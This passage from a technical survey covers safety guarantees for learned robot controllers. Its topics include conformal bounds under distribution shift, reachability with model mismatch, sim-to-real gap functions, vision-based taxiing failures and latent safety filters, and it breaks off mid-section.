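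A flight's margin measures how clearly it meets these requirements. Each calibration score is the predicted margin minus the true one, so subtracting the conformal threshold from a new prediction gives a lower bound on that flight's true margin. Zhao and colleagues wanted this bound to hold for at least 80% of flights.

They repeated the experiment 50 times, each time with 500 calibration flights and 100 test flights. The robust bound's success rate centred above 80%. The ordinary conformal bound fell short of 80% in a harder version, where the drone also had to stay in contact with an observer on the ground, if necessary through other drones. The robust method needed 23 seconds of calibration for five drones and 47 seconds for ten, and then less than a tenth of a second per flight.

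A second form of the method bounds each requirement separately at every time step, which shows the operator what might go wrong, but it was much more cautious than the direct method. In one comparison with a target of 70%, its bounds were correct for all 100 test flights with each of three prediction networks, while the direct method's bounds were correct for 78%, 69% and 87%. The 69% is one flight short of the target, which chance could easily explain.

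The speed fell by less than 2%, but the estimated total-variation shift ρ for the single-drone task was 0.172. This rules out any certificate at 90%, because ρ exceeds α = 0.1. Total variation does not account for how little most scores changed, so it can be very pessimistic about small physical changes.

### Who supplies the bound on the shift

Every robust threshold depends on ρ or w, and the calibration data contain no information about either. Long and colleagues assume the bound is known. Rahaman and colleagues state that nobody can know the size of the shift without prior knowledge. Engineers can choose a value as a safety margin, derive it from physics or estimate it from deployment data.

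Zhao and colleagues estimated ρ for their drones by fitting smooth curves to the scores of calibration and deployment flights and measuring the difference between the curves. They did this to validate the method, using 500 deployment flights. An engineer with that many flights could calibrate on them directly and would not need a bound on the shift. With only a few flights, the estimate would be unreliable, and an underestimate of ρ removes the guarantee. The certificate therefore has the form "at least 80% of the bounds are correct, if the shift is at most ρ".

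Situations that never occurred in calibration are even harder to handle. The f-divergence method of Zhao and colleagues assumes that anything possible in deployment also had a nonzero probability in calibration. Suppose all tests of the car used speeds up to 20 m/s, but 5% of real runs begin at 30 m/s. The likelihood ratio is infinite for those runs. Total variation stays finite, but a bound based on it has to allow for a crash in every one of those runs.

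A Wasserstein bound can cover the new runs if someone knows how much worse the scores can get at 30 m/s. The test data don't contain this information, but the stopping-distance formula does. The protection then comes from a physical model, and conformal prediction accounts only for the remaining random variation.

Adaptive conformal prediction needs no bound because it adjusts the threshold during operation according to recent errors. It guarantees an average error rate over time. Rahaman and colleagues object that this doesn't ensure safety at each moment, since the threshold may adapt only after a failure.

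### Generating data for the new environment

Rahaman and colleagues propose reducing the shift before bounding it. Their method assumes that the robot can observe a quantity describing its surroundings, such as traffic density or visibility. They train a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce realistic prediction errors for each value of this quantity. During operation, the robot measures the quantity, generates matching errors to use as calibration scores, and computes a new threshold. The bound then needs to cover only the difference between generated and real scores, rather than the whole change of environment.

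The test used a simulated two-lane corridor in which a vehicle had to avoid two other moving agents. Ten environments differed in where the agents were heading. Five were used to train the diffusion model, and the other five were held out. The observed quantity was the agents' average sideways speed over a short initial period.

The planner's target was safety in at least 90% of runs. When it planned only once, at the start, a threshold from a single fixed environment led to frequent collisions. Generated scores also led to some collisions without a robust correction, but adding the correction kept safety nearly perfect in all ten environments. Replanning at every step reduced collisions for all methods, even when the predictions were wrong more often than intended, because the vehicle could respond to new observations.

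The correction still needs real data. Rahaman and colleagues estimate the difference between generated and real scores using some real runs from the new environment or, if there are none, runs from the most similar known environments. This substitution is plausible when the new environment lies between familiar ones, as four of the five new environments did; the fifth lay just outside the range. There is no proof that runs from similar environments bound the true difference, and the method does not cover changes that the observed quantity fails to reflect. For instance, a robot that tracks traffic density would not detect that drivers had become more aggressive at the same density.

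Speed is another limit. Planning took 0.042 seconds per step without the diffusion model and up to 0.5 seconds with 500 to 1,000 generated scores. The slowest planning therefore took longer than the simulated vehicle's time step of 0.125 seconds.

### When a new policy causes the shift

A robot can also invalidate its own calibration data by changing its policy. A pedestrian who steps in front of a slow car may wait for a fast one, so data collected under a cautious driving policy do not describe how pedestrians behave around a car with a bolder policy. Recalibrating changes the policy and therefore the pedestrians' behaviour, so the new threshold is out of date as soon as the car uses it.

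Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, handle this by limiting how much the policy changes between rounds of data collection. The car keeps a distance from the pedestrian's predicted path that depends on a radius r. In each round, the method does the following:

1. Run the current policy many times and use conformal prediction to find the radius q that contains the pedestrian's real path with the required probability.
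2. Bound how far a change of policy can move the pedestrian. This bound is a sensitivity constant multiplied by the largest change in the car's commands.
3. Choose a new radius r′ that is at least q plus this bound, and compute the next policy from it.

The change in commands depends on r′, so the last two steps are circular. If the commands change smoothly with the radius, one number κ links them: a change in radius of 1 m moves the pedestrian by at most κ metres. The requirement becomes r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|. For κ < 1 and q ≤ r, its smallest solution is

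r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

In a simulation with quadrotor drones, the initial radius was 8 m, the first round of data gave q = 1.31 m, and κ was 0.6. The next radius was therefore (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6 = 3.82 m. Reducing the radius directly to 1.31 m would have relied on data from drones that were reacting to a much more distant neighbour. By the fifth update, the radius had fallen to about 1 m.

In the car and pedestrian simulation, the target was for the pedestrian to stay within the predicted radius 90% of the time. Each round had 1,000 runs, and the prediction deliberately ignored the pedestrian's reaction to the car. With the correction, the target was met even as the radius shrank. With recalibration alone, the rate dropped to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered once the radius had settled. Methods that kept their original calibration data also fell to nearly zero and did not recover.

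The drone experiment is weaker evidence for safety. All the methods avoided every collision, even those without the correction, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves. The corrected method was more efficient, ending with a smaller radius and making more progress towards the goal. The convergence proof requires κ < 1/3, so it does not cover the κ of 0.6 used here, although the radius did settle in the experiment.

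A safety filter can cause the same problem without any other agents. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a correctly calibrated margin makes a safe system unsafe. The state is a single number x, which starts between 0 and 1 and must not become negative. The robot's model assumes ẋ = u, but the true dynamics are ẋ = −(1 + x)u, so every command moves x in the opposite direction from the one the model predicts.

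The calibration policy always applies u = −0.3, which increases x in the true system and keeps it safe. Conformal prediction bounds the model's error at about 1.34 in 90% of these runs. With this margin, a control barrier function filter requires u to be at least 1.34 − 0.5x, which the model predicts will push x strongly away from zero. In the true system, these commands decrease x instead, and it becomes negative within 1.2 time units from every starting point. The error bound was correct for the calibration policy, but the filter's larger commands increase the model's error.

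The remedy is again to allow for the shift in advance, so the next margin must be at least the newly measured error plus a bound on how much the policy update can increase that error. If the first margin is unsafe, the first round is unprotected, but from the second round onwards the guarantee holds with the chosen confidence for each update.

That guarantee depends on the sensitivity constant, which limits how strongly a change in commands can affect the later motion and the model's error. Computing it requires limits on how fast the true dynamics can vary, but these dynamics are unknown. The resulting bound also grows exponentially with the length of the run, so it can become too conservative for long tasks. Engineers can estimate a smaller constant from data, but the probability that this estimate is too low reduces the confidence in the certificate.

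## When the robot's dynamics differ from the model

A worst-case analysis can account for errors in the dynamics model before the robot runs, because the disturbance d can represent modelling errors as well as wind. *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2024) uses d this way.

### When the guarantee transfers in full

Suppose the real robot moves according to ẋ = g(x, u), where g is unknown, and that for every state x and control u, some d in D gives f(x, u, d) = g(x, u). The real motion is then one that the adversary in the Hamilton–Jacobi game could choose. V(x) is the margin that the controller can guarantee against all such motions, so it can guarantee at least that margin on the real robot. Every state with V(x) > 0 remains safe, and the proof for the safety filter still holds. The argument uses no probabilities, and the model error may vary from state to state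 and from one instant to the next.

Allowing for model error makes the robot more cautious. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) explains that a tight disturbance bound leaves the robot more freedom, but the bound must be wide enough to capture the unknown dynamics. Suppose an engineer does not trust the dry-road figure of 8 m/s² for the braking car and plans for 6 m/s². From 20 m/s, the car then needs 20²/(2 × 6) = 33 m to stop instead of 25 m. It will stop in time on any road that allows at least 6 m/s². The wet road allows only 4 m/s², so a car that starts braking 33 m from the wall hits it at about 12 m/s. To stop in time on the wet road as well, the car must start braking 50 m from the wall.

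The safety guarantee depends on how reliable the disturbance bound is. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) notes that the guarantee is deterministic if the bound is known in advance, but only probabilistic if it is estimated as the robot runs.

Safety does not require the model to match every velocity. In *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, Lützow and Althoff (2024) use a weaker condition called reachset conformance. It requires that, for every initial state and command sequence, the model's reachable outputs at each time step include all of the real system's reachable outputs. This condition is necessary and sufficient for safety properties to transfer from the model to the system. To obtain such a model, they adjust its uncertainty sets so that the computed reachable sets are as small as possible while still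 containing every measurement. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) applies the same idea to tests on physical robots. A finite number of measurements can show that a model fails the condition but cannot prove that the model meets it.

### Assuming the wrong grip

Underestimating the road's grip is safe for the braking car, because extra grip only helps it. A car that also steers can fail whether grip is underestimated or overestimated. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradient-free method to train a value function for an eight-variable car model. The function takes the friction between tyre and road as an extra input, so a filter can use it to find the safe region at any assumed friction. The car fails if its centre of gravity leaves the track.

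The simulations covered 81 combinations of true and assumed friction, with 30 runs each. Without the filter, the deliberately bad task controller drove the car off the track in every run. When the assumed friction was correct or off by about 0.10, the filter kept the car on the track in every run. Larger errors caused failures, whether the assumed friction was too high or too low.

| True friction | Assumed friction | Runs in which the car left the track |
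| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |

With an error of 0.30, the car left the track in roughly 90% of runs. A filter that assumes too much grip intervenes too little, while one that assumes too little issues commands for a car that responds differently from the real one. Underestimating friction therefore doesn't protect the car by itself, because the containment argument applies only when the analysis covers a range of friction values that includes the true one. An analysis for friction 0.72 alone doesn't cover a car with friction 0.92.

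Sahin and colleagues also tested a filter that takes the lowest value over a band of ±10% around the assumed friction. It had no failures when the band was centred on the true friction. However, this minimum can be higher than the value of the full game, because each value in the band is for a controller that knows the friction. A controller that must cope with the whole band may do worse.

They then put the filter on a full-size electric car, and a professional driver tried to drive it off the track. The surface had a friction coefficient of about 0.92, and the filter assumed values from 0.80 to 1.00. The car stayed on the track in every session, at accelerations of up to about 1 g. These friction errors lie within or close to the range that was harmless in simulation, so the test does not show where a real car would begin to fail. In separate laps under an autonomous racing controller,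 the largest accelerations the car reached differed from the model's by up to 3.2 m/s² in some directions, and the car still stayed on the track.

### A margin inside the training loss

A learned value function adds its own errors to those in the model. ConDR, a method by Givens and colleagues, uses a single margin to guard against both. It modifies DeepReach, whose loss penalises dangerous errors and overly cautious ones equally.

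Let s be the second term of the reachability equation, evaluated for the network:

s(x, T) = H(x, ∇V_θ) − ∂V_θ/∂T.

If V_θ ≤ h and s ≥ 0 everywhere, then V_θ never exceeds the true value V. To see why, suppose the controller always takes the action that attains the maximum in H. The time remaining shrinks as the robot moves, so the learned value changes at the rate ∇V_θ · f − ∂V_θ/∂T. This rate is at least s for any disturbance, so the learned value never falls below its starting level, V_θ(x, T). The margin h is at least as large as the learned value, so the controller guarantees a margin of at least V_θ(x, T). The true V is the best margin that any controller can guarantee, so it is at least V_θ. Every unsafe state therefore has V_θ ≤ 0, and the learned unsafe set contains the true one.

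ConDR requires s ≥ ε instead of s ≥ 0, where ε is a chosen positive margin. (Givens and colleagues define the residual with the opposite sign, so they require it to be at most −ε.) If the real and modelled Hamiltonians, both computed with the learned gradient, differ by at most ε at every state and horizon, then the real s is at least ε − ε = 0, and the argument above applies to the real robot.

The first condition holds for any network weights, because ConDR writes the value as

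V_θ(x, T) = h(x) − T · softplus(N_θ(x, T)),

where softplus is a smooth function whose output is always positive. Training has to achieve the second condition, and the loss has three terms:

1. Wherever s is below ε, the network pays for the shortfall ε − s. This is the one-sided loss.
2. At every point, it pays the smaller of |s − ε| and h − V_θ. This term stops the network from labelling everything unsafe, since it pushes either s towards ε or V_θ towards h.
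3. Wherever s is above ε, it pays for the excess, but at only 15% of the rate for a shortfall.

The second term is essential. Without it, the third term and the margin, the network labelled every state of Air3D unsafe. With the resulting filter, 35% of runs had collisions, compared with 18% with no filter. A filter takes its override action from the gradient of V_θ, and a network that labels every state unsafe probably has no useful gradient.

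If training succeeded perfectly, the learned value would be at most εT below the true one. In the aircraft tests, ε was 0.02 and T was 1, so this bound was 0.02, compared with a collision distance of 0.25. When errors are large, the same uniform margin excludes many safe states. At 20 m/s, rain changes the car's Hamiltonian by 10 m/s, because full braking cancels only half of the rate at which the value falls. With ε = 10 m/s and a horizon of 5 s, the time the car needs to stop on the wet road, the boundary moves from 25 m to 75 m. A disturbance bound on the brakes alone puts it at 50 m. With the uniform margin, even a parked car would need 50 m of clearance.

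Training does not ensure that s ≥ ε everywhere, or even that s ≥ 0. Givens and colleagues checked 200,000 random points for each system and found that ConDR still violated one of the two original conditions at 1% to 3% of them. DeepReach and MADR, the adversarial version of DeepReach-MPC, violated one at 25% to 52% of the points. If the worst violation anywhere were δ, the guarantee could be restored by treating a state as safe only if its value is above δT. However, the proof requires a δ that holds at every point, and sampling can only provide one that holds for, say, 99% of them.

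For small systems, a solver can check every point in the domain. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) uses an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a logical formula or proves that none exist. The solver searches for a point where the residual exceeds a chosen limit. If it finds one, the network trains further on samples near that point and the search restarts. If it proves there is none, the learned value differs from the true one by at most the limit times the horizon, plus a bound on the error at T = 0. The worked example has only two state variables, position and speed. The method is hard to extend to a 13-dimensional quadrotor because the formula contains the entire network and problems of this kind are undecidable in general.

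### Labels, collisions and model mismatch

The two aircraft problems have known solutions, so Givens and colleagues could count wrong labels directly.

| System | Error | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air3D | Unsafe states labelled safe | 0.22% | 2.66% | 0.09% |
| Air3D | Safe states labelled unsafe | 0.59% | 0.21% | 0.71% |
| Air6D | Unsafe states labelled safe | 1.23% | 1.96% | 0.06% |
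| Air6D | Safe states labelled unsafe | 0.32% | 0.40% | 0.65% |

On Air3D, four of the five ConDR networks had no false-safe states at all, and the fifth accounts for the whole average.

They then used each network as a safety filter. In the aircraft games, the pursuer either steered straight at the evader or followed a learned worst-case strategy. The nine-dimensional problem with three vehicles and the problem of a quadrotor near a pillar had no adversary. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

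| System and starting states | No filter | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air3D, known to be safe, direct pursuit | 17.8% | 4.6% | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| Air3D, known to be safe, learned pursuer | 21.5% | 4.0% | 17.2% | 0.4% |
| Air6D, known to be safe, direct pursuit | 14.0% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| Air6D, known to be safe, learned pursuer | 16.0% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Air3D, not checked | 26.5% | 8.3% | 21.9% | 4.7% |
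| Air6D, not checked | 18.2% | 11.8% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| Three vehicles (9 variables), not checked | 15.5% | 12.6% | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor (13 variables), not checked | 8.5% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 5.2% |

Some collisions from unchecked starting states may have been unavoidable. On Air6D with the learned pursuer, however, ConDR collided in 7.8% of runs even though a perfect controller could have avoided every collision. Wrong labels can hardly be the main cause, because the network labelled only 0.06% of unsafe states as safe. The override action is a more likely cause, since an inaccurate gradient can turn the aircraft the wrong way. A test combining ConDR and MADR also suggests this. The combination cut MADR's false-safe rate on Air6D from 1.96% to 0.23%, but its collision rate with the learned pursuer was 11.8%, no better than MADR's.

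A simpler remedy is to keep DeepReach and raise the threshold at which its filter intervenes. On Air3D, this also removed all collisions, but the filters for DeepReach and MADR then intervened 60% to 80% more often than ConDR's. ConDR had less of an advantage on Air6D. When Givens and colleagues shifted the thresholds to give every network the same false-safe rate, ConDR's unsafe set was about as large as DeepReach's.

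The model-mismatch test made the pursuer faster by a fraction M and the evader slower by the same fraction, while the filter kept using the original speeds. It compared separate networks trained with ε = 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. For each network, the collision rate stayed roughly level until M was about equal to ε and then rose. With ε = 0, it rose almost as fast as DeepReach's. The theorem predicts this pattern, but the numerical match between M and ε is particular to these problems, because M is a fraction of a speed while ε is a rate at which the value changes. For another robot, an engineer would have to work out the size of the error that a given mismatch causes in the Hamiltonian.

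The extra tolerance reduced accuracy, with the overlap between the learned and true unsafe sets falling roughly in proportion to ε. The theorem guarantees only that unsafe states are not labelled safe. The robot can therefore still collide when the mismatch is below ε if the filter's override action is poor.

### Measuring the gap with a simulator

Both ε and D require a figure for how wrong the model is. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, obtain one by comparing a simple model f with a high-fidelity simulator f̂, a program that includes details the model leaves out, such as mass and friction. Their simulation-gap function γ bounds the difference after one time step:

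|f̂ᵢ(x, u) − fᵢ(x, u)| ≤ γᵢ(x, u) for every state variable i, state x and command u.

They compute it in four steps:

1. Choose sample states so that every state lies within a distance r of one of them.
2. From each sample, run the model and the simulator for one time step under every command on a finite list, and record the differences.
3. Fit a function that is at least as large as the recorded difference at every sample and whose largest value is as small as possible. It is a weighted sum of chosen terms, such as the square of an angle.
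4. Add Lr to cover the states between samples, where L limits how fast the difference and the fitted function can change with the state.

The last step assumes Lipschitz continuity, which means that between two states, a function with Lipschitz constant L changes by at most L times their distance. Denser samples therefore give a tighter bound. For a simulated pendulum, reducing r from 0.0110 to 0.0056 cut the largest bound on the velocity gap from 0.203 to 0.066 rad/s. Reducing r further to 0.0022 only lowered it to 0.056 rad/s, and the data collection and fitting took 1.9 hours. The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for a grid.

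The controller must then allow for any next state in f(x, u) ± γ(x, u). This disturbance bound varies with the state and command, so the containment argument applies, with the simulator in place of the real robot. Sangeerth and colleagues used symbolic control, which divides the state space into cells and allows a command in a cell only if all the cells it might lead to are acceptable. Including the gap shrank the set in which the controller could keep the pendulum. The simulated pendulum left its permitted range under a controller designed without the gap, but stayed inside under one designed with it. A TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, also hit an obstacle in the simulator until its controller included the gap.

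Because a poor choice of terms in step 3 makes the bound needlessly large, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. They tested it on a pendulum and on a robot whose Mecanum wheels let it move sideways. Again, the controllers failed in the simulator without the gap function and succeeded with it. Data collection and training for the wheeled robot took about a day and a half. Because the flexible network can vary sharply between samples, its Lipschitz constant of 10 added about 0.17 m to the bound, more than the largest gap the network had fitted, which was 0.11 m.

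These methods assume that the simulator gives the same result every time. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, tested the earlier TurtleBot controller in a simulator with random noise. It collided 44 times in 1,000 runs from the same starting state. They then repeated each one-step simulation 1,000 times, compared the average with the model, and widened the bound to allow for the error in that average. This requires an upper limit on the variance of the noise, which they estimated from data. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs. For a noisy pendulum, the average of 1,000 runs stayed within the permitted range.

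The theorem covers only the average trajectory, with about 96% confidence for the TurtleBot and 94% for the pendulum. Individual runs can hit an obstacle even when the average path avoids it. The evidence for individual runs comes from the experiment, which had no collisions in 1,000 runs. By the rollout bound, this means a collision rate of at most 0.3% from that starting state, with 95% confidence.

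The published TurtleBot figures also do not explain the success. In one step of 0.01 s, the robot can drive at most 1 cm, but the bound allows the simulator to differ from the model by 11 cm. Inserting the listed constants into the theorem's formula gives about 2 cm, still twice the distance the robot can drive. No controller can guarantee that the robot avoids obstacles if an adversary can move it farther in each step than its own wheels can. Sangeerth and colleagues omit the details of the controller design, so it is unclear how they used the bound in it.

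### What samples cannot show about model error

The weakest assumption in a simulation-gap function is the value of the constant L, which these methods estimate from the same kind of data they use for the bound. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* that data alone cannot justify such a constant.

Suppose a robot's dynamics are known only from a finite set of one-step measurements, and a planned sequence of commands passes through a state with no measurement nearby. Changing the true dynamics only near that state could shift the robot's next position a distance *a* to the left or to the right without affecting any measurement. The two resulting robots fit the data equally well but are 2*a* apart after that step, so a certificate valid for both must allow for positions at least that far apart. Because *a* can be arbitrarily large, a method must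 assume some limit on the model error away from the data, leave the plan uncertified, or return a set of unlimited width.

Measurements can be used to test a proposed L. If two measured errors differ by more than L times the distance between their states and commands, plus an allowance for noise, then L is too small or the noise bound is wrong. Passing this test does not prove that L holds at other states. In one experiment, the model error varied about 32 times as fast as the declared constant allowed, yet the measurements passed the test, and the method certified a plan that took the simulated robot into an obstacle. When the constant, already too small, was halved, the test rejected it in only 9 of 140 conditions.

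A defensible L has to come from outside the data, for example from equations of motion whose parameters have known ranges. Given a valid L, Huang and colleagues' ForeReach method bounds the model error around each planned state, computes all positions the robot might reach, and certifies the plan only if none of them touches an obstacle.

The location of measurements can matter more than their number. In a simulated car with six state variables, a simpler method fitted one error bound to all the data and applied it everywhere. For plans that left the measured region, its predicted sets contained 42% of the true trajectories with 25 measurements, but only 4.5% with 400. The extra measurements all came from the region already covered, so they narrowed the bound without adding information about other regions. With 400 measurements, ForeReach certified none of these plans. For short command sequences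 from a learned policy, taking the 400 measurements in the regions the policy visits raised the share of safe plans that ForeReach certified from 69.5% to 97.1%.

### From the simulator to the real robot

A simulation-gap function measures the distance between two computer programs, the model and the simulator. The model's error on a real robot is at most γ plus the difference between the simulator and the robot, and none of these case studies measured that difference. Suppose a simulator of the braking car assumes dry asphalt. The formula v²/(2a) might agree with the simulator to within a few centimetres, but the car would still need twice the predicted distance in the rain. Sangeerth and Jagtap say successful transfer depends on the simulator closely resembling reality, and the 2026 work leaves measuring the gap with real data to future research.

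In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) estimated the gap between simulation and the real robot from runs on the Robotarium, a testbed of small wheeled robots, and on a four-legged robot. They added this gap to the model as uncertainty and verified the controller in simulation, so only the gap measurement needed hardware. Their bound holds with a chosen minimum probability rather than in every case. It applies only to the robots as they were during those runs, so a heavier load, worn parts or a different body would require new measurements.

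## Safe regions learned from camera images and applied to unseen scenes and robots

A simulator that renders realistic images can map a robot's state to the image its camera would capture. In a fixed scene, each state x produces one image o(x), and a camera-based policy responds with the command π(o(x)). The command is therefore a function of the state, so reachability analysis can treat the policy like any other fixed controller.

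### An aircraft that taxies by camera

*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) applies this idea to TaxiNet, a neural network used to keep a simulated Cessna on the centreline of a runway. The network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ from images taken by a camera on the right wing. A controller then sets the turn rate to tan(−0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂), where p̂ and θ̂ are the estimates. The aircraft moves at 5 m/s and fails if it gets 10 m or more from the centreline.

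The analysis has three steps:

1. Lay a grid with 101 points per axis over the distance from the centreline, the position along the runway and the heading. This gives about a million states.
2. Render the camera image at each grid point, run the network on it and record the resulting command.
3. Solve the reachability equation for V_π on the grid, with the recorded commands in place of the maximum over controls.

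This took 6.5 hours, mostly to render images and run the network. Simulating a full run from every grid point would have taken an estimated 67.5 days, because each run needs new images all along its path, while the reachability computation needs only one image per grid point.

Chakraborty and Bansal also computed the unsafe set for a perfect network, whose estimates always match the true state. TaxiNet's unsafe set was larger, especially near the edges of the runway when the aircraft faced outwards and the camera saw little of the runway. It was also larger to the right of the centreline than to the left, because the camera is on the right wing and has a narrower view of the runway from there.

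At 110 m along the runway, the unsafe set had an unexpected bulge. In a simulation started from a state in this bulge, the aircraft followed a marking at the side of the runway as if it were the centreline. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking in the images with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft stayed on course. Random testing can also find this failure, taking 145 simulations on average, or about 15 minutes at 6 seconds each, but it doesn't show which other states share the failure.

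### Time of day, clouds and new runways

The same bulge was smaller at night, when the side marking was too dark to mislead the network. Elsewhere, darkness made the aircraft less safe. At 190 m along the runway, some states near the left edge were safe in the morning, but at night the aircraft left the runway from them because the centreline was hard to see.

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, replaced the grid with a DeepReach network and added the time of day and cloud cover to its inputs. One network could then represent the unsafe set for morning, evening and night, under clear or overcast skies. Training a single network for all five runways was unstable, so they trained one for each. The computation took 15 hours, compared with 19 for a grid.

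On the runway examined in detail, the unsafe set was similar in the morning and the evening, although the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway in the evening. Clouds also made little difference, because TaxiNet averages neighbouring pixels before processing an image, which removes much of the change in colour. The visible difference between two images is therefore a poor guide to how far the boundary moves. In the 2022 study, a wheeled robot with a different vision network drove into one particular wall indoors. Giving that wall the colour of another wall was enough to make the network steer towards open floor.

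The size of the network's estimation error does not reliably identify unsafe states either. The aircraft recovered and stayed on the runway from some states with large errors, but eventually left it from others with small errors. Chakraborty and colleagues also trained five versions of TaxiNet and checked whether disagreement among them revealed the unsafe states. All five agreed on a wrong estimate in some unsafe states, and they disagreed in some safe ones.

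They then used the computed unsafe sets to label images and trained a classifier to recognise images from unsafe states. They trained it on morning and night images from three runways and tested it on evening images from those three and two new ones. They used conformal prediction to set the classifier's threshold so that it should catch 99.5% of the unsafe images, but this guarantee did not cover the evening images, which came from a different distribution. In the evening tests, the classifier caught 99.2% on average, but only 98.1% on one new runway under a clear sky. On the other new runway it caught 99.9%, but it misclassified almost 30% of all images there, mostly through false alarms. Recalibration with images from the test conditions raised the average to 99.5% but caused more false alarms.

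Each time the classifier flagged an image, a fallback controller reduced the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s. This cut the unsafe share of the state space from 25.75% to 14.83%. The system processed 25 images per second, so the fallback could brake at only 0.25 m/s² and needed 20 seconds to stop the aircraft.

Retraining TaxiNet on images from unsafe states shrank the unsafe set by 20%. However, on a runway outside the retraining data, some states that had been safe became unsafe, and the aircraft still failed where another runway joined from the right. All these results apply to images from the X-Plane flight simulator, and the unsafe sets do not account for possible differences in real images.

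### Latent safety filters

The taxiing analysis requires a short list of numbers that determines the image, and a formula for the failure set. Neither is available for a robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets, because the sweets are hidden inside the bag and their motion depends on how the bag folds. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore proposed the latent safety filter, whose value function takes a neural network's internal encoding of the observations as its state.

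They build the filter in four steps:

1. Train a world model on recorded robot data. Its encoder compresses the camera images and joint readings into a list of numbers z, the latent state. Its transition model predicts the next latent state z′ from z and an action a.
2. Label the recorded images in which a failure is visible, such as sweets on the table, and train a classifier ℓ(z) whose output is negative for these images and positive for the others. The classifier takes the place of the margin h.
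3. Use reinforcement learning to solve the safety Bellman equation in the latent space, V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of the average of V(z′)}, with a discount factor. Each training run starts from a recorded observation and continues with predicted latent states, which researchers call an imagined future. The real robot does not have to fail again during this step.
4. During operation, predict the z′ that would follow the task policy's proposed action. Unless V(z′) is above a small positive threshold, override the action with that of a safety policy trained together with V.

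The equation averages over the possible next states instead of taking the worst case, so even an exact solution would not protect against the worst disturbance. The world model also cannot predict a kind of failure that is missing from its data, so somebody has to record some failures first.

Nakamura and colleagues checked the method against a known boundary using a simulated car that drives at constant speed and must steer around a circular obstacle. The latent filter received an image and the car's heading. Another filter, trained with the same learning algorithm, received the true state.

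| Filter's input | Share of all states that are false-safe | Share of all states wrongly labelled unsafe | Safe starting states from which its policy avoided the obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image and heading | 0.3% | 2.1% | 240 of 250 |
| True state | 1.1% | 0.8% | 246 of 250 |

The world model had learned from 2,000 random drives that covered the small arena well. When the data contained no right turns, the filter also labelled states unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. Missing data made the filter too cautious here, but it can also make a filter not cautious enough.

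### Toppling blocks and spilled sweets

In a simulated task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a ban on contact would have made the task impossible. In one recorded failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected the fallen blocks at step 28.

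Over 50 starting positions, the task policy knocked over a red block 36% of the time without a filter. The latent filter reduced this to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. A filter that estimated the probability of failure instead of the smallest margin was hard to tune. With a risk threshold of 0.1, it reduced failures to 28%. A threshold of 0.05 reduced them to 22% but left 70% of the tasks unfinished.

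For the test with a real arm and an open bag of Skittles, Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 1,000 random movements, 150 lifts without a spill and 150 lifts with a spill. They made a task policy that would often spill by training it to imitate people who lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was secretly sealed. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of the four spills involved a single sweet, and the fourth about a quarter of the bag. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy, which dropped one sweet in 15 runs both with and without it.

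They then replayed a recorded movement known to cause a spill, this time with bags and a background that were not in the training data. The filter prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags, and from a red bag on a black tablecloth. It failed with bags of classic and peanut M&M's, though with the classic M&M's it began to intervene before the spill.

The M&M's bags were stiffer than the Skittles bags, and some of their contents differed in weight. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar objects because it builds on a vision network trained on a much larger set of images. The transition model was trained only on the motion of Skittles bags, so it had no basis for predicting how a stiffer bag would move. There are too few tests to establish this explanation, but it matches the taxiing results, which also showed that a change in appearance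 can be harmless and that something that looks familiar may still behave differently.

### How a world model can predict a safe outcome for a dangerous action

In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a simulated car must avoid a circle and a rectangle. The training data contain no drives into the rectangle. When the world model predicts images of such a drive, they show the car reaching the rectangle and then suddenly reappearing in a safe place.

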